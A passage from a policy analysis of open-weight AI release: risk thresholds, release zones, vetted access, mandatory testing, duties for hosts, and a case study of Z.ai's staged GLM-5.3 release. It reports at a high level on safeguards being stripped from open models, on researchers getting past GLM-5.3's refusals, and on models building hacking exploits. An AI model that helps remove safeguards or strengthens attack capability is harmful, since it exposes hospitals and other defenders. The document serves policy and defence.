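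- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what rules and oversight. For published weights this could be a hospital, a bank or a private machine in any country.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, operators' mistakes and odd behaviour that appears after retraining.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a harm possible, especially any "bottleneck" ability without which the harm could not happen.
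- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release would create more risk than society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for deciding when that happens and recommends weighing all four together.

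The threshold should be set at a lower measured ability for open models than for closed ones, because criminals can retrain an open model. Suppose evaluators score hacking ability from 0 to 100 and consider 70 dangerous in criminals' hands. A model scores 60 as shipped, and 75 after a skilled team removes its refusals and trains it further. If the model stays closed, criminals get at most 60, and less if the filters work. If the developer publishes the weights, criminals can get 75. A score of 60 is therefore acceptable for the closed version but too high for the open one. If retraining always added 15 points, an open model would have to score below 55 as shipped.

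A developer can account for others retraining an open model either by testing a retrained copy or by setting a lower limit for the copy it releases. Doing both in full would count the same effect twice. Some extra margin still makes sense, because an open model reaches more people and the testers may not have found the best way to retrain it.

Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. Under the framework, the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of the society that receives it. But published weights become available in every country at once, so a developer who based the release decision on well-defended banks would also expose clinics that can barely keep their computers running.

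The result of this assessment puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified copies | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and reassesses |

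The yellow zone differs most between open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can sell a yellow model to the public behind identity checks and filters. The developer of an open model loses those controls on publication, so in practice a yellow rating means withholding the full weights for now. If a model turns out to be red after its release, only measures outside the model remain, such as warnings and repairs.

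### Tiered release and vetted access

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers publish an advanced model's weights only when they can show that doing so is safe. Most current models would probably remain freely available. A model above the danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified identities and credentials, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit approved scientists. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

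Approved downloads have led to leaks. A Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, both after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders. The think tank's other option, a sandbox, is safer because researchers use the model on computers controlled by someone else and never hold the weights. If they could retrain the model and record its internal values there, the sandbox would preserve much of the research benefit of open weights, but it would not help a hospital that has to keep patient records on its own machines.

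Vetting can shut out defenders who need access. Saxe complained in 2026 that attackers were gaining near-frontier open models just as defenders were being refused Anthropic's Mythos. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer them, whereas Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. A lasting restriction keeps criminals out more effectively, but it also makes a volunteer who maintains a small software project depend on a company's approval process.

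### Mandatory tests

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei supported mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks new training methods might make open models safer.

Mandatory tests would be fair only if they examined each model in the form attackers would use. That means testing the public version of a closed model, with its filters on, and a deliberately retrained copy of an open one. Testing both as shipped would make the open model look safer than it is, while testing both without safeguards would ignore the protection a closed developer provides.

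Amodei's statement doesn't set a pass mark, which would matter most to open developers because they cannot rescue a failed model by adding filters.

### Duties for hosts and spending on resilience

Some companies distribute open models as files, and others run them for customers who lack the hardware. Tse and colleagues propose shifting identity checks and monitoring to these companies, since the developer can no longer do either. A company that runs the model can read requests and ban customers. A file-sharing site such as Hugging Face can monitor only downloads, but it could ask who is downloading and remove copies whose makers advertise that they stripped out the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face carries thousands of such copies, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Removing them would inconvenience some defenders, who may also want a model that doesn't refuse.

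According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 imposes a duty of this kind, but only on organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion, which need a security review before they offer the model as a service. A criminal would be more likely to choose a small host, which needs no review. Saxe also expects an underground market in access to open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. Duties for hosts would therefore work best against people who won't make much effort to get around them.

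Spending on resilience doesn't require anyone to follow release rules. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that security and biosecurity agencies set up teams to track AI-enabled attacks, and that they rehearse emergencies in which a cyberattack also disrupts essential services. It also calls for closer control of sensitive biological databases, laboratory equipment and materials. Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, these measures could also allow developers to release more capable models, because a more resilient society can absorb more risk. But hospitals and water companies are slow to change, and a model can be released before they adapt.

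### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release before it published the framework. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it gave selected partners access first and promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after further safety work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework with Z.ai, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

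| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and begins access for selected partners |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 6 September | Hugging Face lists 37 compressed and 3 retrained versions |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its tests |
| 29 October | The press reports Irregular's tests |
| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its results |

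Modified copies appeared almost at once. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* offers compressed versions that run on less powerful machines. By early September the model's own page on Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month. Compression is usually harmless. The page doesn't show whether anyone had removed the safeguards from the three retrained versions. By 30 September unlocked copies were circulating online, according to Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site whose machine-written report summarises an article in The Decoder.

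A staged release also needs to cover the whole family of models. Z.ai delayed the full model's weights but released those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence with almost no conditions. The Flash release apparently came first, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports it while describing the full weights as still to come. Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA. If both reports are right, attackers could download a capable smaller version while Z.ai was still testing the full model.

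Two weeks is enough for a quick check of one kind of ability. UK and US government testers produced their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills in the 11 days between its announcement and the release of its weights. A fuller assessment takes longer. CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the model's release, and its GLM-5.3 report came 34 days after that model's announcement. The Japanese results, covered by 日本時事新聞, came nine weeks after the weights were released. A developer's own staff can start earlier than outsiders, but they would struggle to fit a serious attempt at malicious retraining into two weeks, let alone fix any problems it revealed.

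Two weeks also gives defenders little time for repairs. Suppose they began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and fixed half of the remaining exposed systems every three months. About 38% of the systems would still have been exposed on 14 August, and 34% on 28 August. At the same rate, about 90% of systems with flaws that GLM-5.3 itself revealed on 14 August would still have been exposed when the weights were released.

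The extra safety work also had little lasting effect, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past the safeguards a month later. Z.ai's "trusted access" programme, which reserves the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, can control those functions only on Z.ai's own service. Z.ai named an approximate release date before it had finished the tests, and there is no report that any result would have cancelled the release. The fortnight seems to have served more to give notice of the release than to decide whether it should happen.

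Notice still has some value, because it gave partners an early look and let everyone else know when to expect the weights. No one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), which cites Nathan Lambert. That is mildly reassuring, although investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

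### One model under each proposal

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer finishes a model that matches the best closed models at hacking and is a year behind them in biology. The developer wants to publish the weights. The table shows how each proposal would probably treat the model.

| Proposal | Hacking: level with the frontier | Biology: a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | Standard tests, including on a modified copy; probably yellow, so staged or restricted release | Lighter tests because of the lag, though red lines still apply |
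| Tiered release | No public weights until the developer shows that release is safe; vetted users and sandboxes first | The developer must show safety here too |
| Mandatory testing | Government-required test before release | Tested as well, because the model is highly capable overall |
| Duties for hosts | Identity checks and monitoring after release | The same, but less useful against someone who needs only a few answers |
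| Spending on resilience | Faster repairs | Checks on DNA orders, faster vaccines |

The three proposals that govern release would all withhold the weights at first and require tests that cover both subjects. Two of them would explicitly give vetted users access in the meantime. The three proposals differ on who decides about release. Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the developer decides, with outside auditors in some cases, whereas mandatory testing gives a government at least some say.

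The proposals also differ on biology. Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how far a model is behind the closed frontier, and ask only for simplified evaluation and self-governance when it is well behind. But the frontier keeps rising, so a model a year behind in December 2026 is about as capable as the closed models of December 2025. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Anthropic had already flagged an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developer should therefore check the red lines first and use the lag only to decide how much further testing to do.

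The lag could still matter if other open models already had the same biological ability, because withholding this one would then protect very little. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework explicitly accounts for this, whereas a strict demand for proof of safety might block the model anyway.

The two subjects also call for different remedies. In hacking, delaying a release helps because it gives defenders time to make repairs. If they fix half of the systems still exposed every three months, reaching 90% would take about ten months, but a rival would probably publish an equally capable open model within four to seven months. A delay of roughly four to seven months, with early access for as many defenders as possible, looks much more useful than a delay of two weeks.

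In biology, delaying release by a few months would change little, because new vaccines and better checks on DNA suppliers take longer. A more promising option, if it works in a model this large, is to leave out the dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data or confining that knowledge to a removable module. The developer would have to choose this before training began. It could then publish the reduced model once the delay to address hacking risks was over, and let vetted biologists use the complete model on the developer's servers.

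### Objections to release rules

One objection is that nobody knows where to draw the lines. *Beyond the Binary* compares reports on AI and biological weapons from the US National Academies and RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet produce such a weapon without considerable expert help, but they examined different kinds of AI and conveyed very different levels of urgency. A framework that relies on overall judgement leaves room for such differences, which a developer keen to publish could exploit.

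A yellow line, which triggers closer examination, can be approximate because setting it too low only delays the developer. A red line needs better evidence because a mistake could deprive everyone of a useful model. Regulators can revise both lines, as the scientific board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does when it reviews new technology. This approach is sound as long as someone other than the developer sets the lines and publishes them before the tests.

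Release thresholds should also depend on what a model can do rather than its size. According to its Hugging Face page, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but its hacking ability grew faster during further training than Z.ai expected. A rule that required tests only for new base models would have missed this, but the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework would catch it because it requires new tests after a material change in training methods.

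Critics also point out that one developer abroad can ignore the rules. A company that delays its model for six months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, without making anyone safer. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten China too. It is slightly encouraging that a Chinese company chose to delay GLM-5.3 without any known legal duty.

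This reply is stronger for biology than for hacking. A pandemic would harm every government, but many governments hack each other and may not want to give up a useful tool. For hacking, a rule in one country mostly delays access until someone elsewhere publishes an equivalent model.

The remaining objection is that testing favours large firms, which can afford specialists and lawyers. Amodei would spare less capable models most of the burden, as would Tse and colleagues, but that doesn't help a mid-sized company that makes a frontier open model. Such a company could afford the test itself, since OpenAI's simulated attacker had at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, less than 1% of the hundreds of millions it costs to train a leading model. A long delay would hurt more, though the company could earn something from hosted access while it waited, as Z.ai did. A government institute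 could also run the tests at public expense.

### Common tests and shared reports

These proposals need tests whose results other people can use. After GLM-5.3 came out, two companies and government institutes in two countries tested it separately over about six weeks, with different tasks and numbers of attempts. If the institutes agreed on the number of attempts, the software settings and whether to remove the safeguards first, they could divide the work and accept each other's results. A developer would then face one round of tests instead of one per country, which would reduce the burden on smaller firms.

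*Beyond the Binary* proposes that the international network of safety institutes set such standards. The British and American institutes have already tested one model, Kimi K3, together. Wider cooperation is harder because some test tasks have to stay secret so that developers cannot train on them, and the United States and China are unlikely to share their best hacking tests. The two countries could still run their own tests on the same few older models to learn roughly how their scores compare.

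Staged release also needs a shared way to report problems. If a partner finds a dangerous ability in the first week, the developer, the other partners and the makers of affected software need to hear about it in time to act. After release, a report has to identify the exact version of the model. That is difficult with open weights, because compressing or retraining a model produces files that don't match the original's digital fingerprint. A site that blocked one unlocked copy of GLM-5.3 by its fingerprint would not recognise the same copy after someone compressed it.

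Hosting sites therefore need a common record of which model each copy comes from. Hugging Face already lists derived versions, but it relies largely on what uploaders declare. Tse and colleagues describe methods that infer a copy's origin from its weights, or from a hidden mark that the developer puts in them. A determined person can defeat both methods, but they would still help sites find copies whose origin nobody tried to hide.

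Vetting could be shared as well. A hospital's security team now has to apply to each developer separately, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion. If developers accepted a common credential, a defender could apply once, before an emergency, and use whichever model suited the job. The issuer would need to check applicants carefully and be able to cancel credentials quickly, because anyone who stole one would gain access to every participating developer's most dangerous models.
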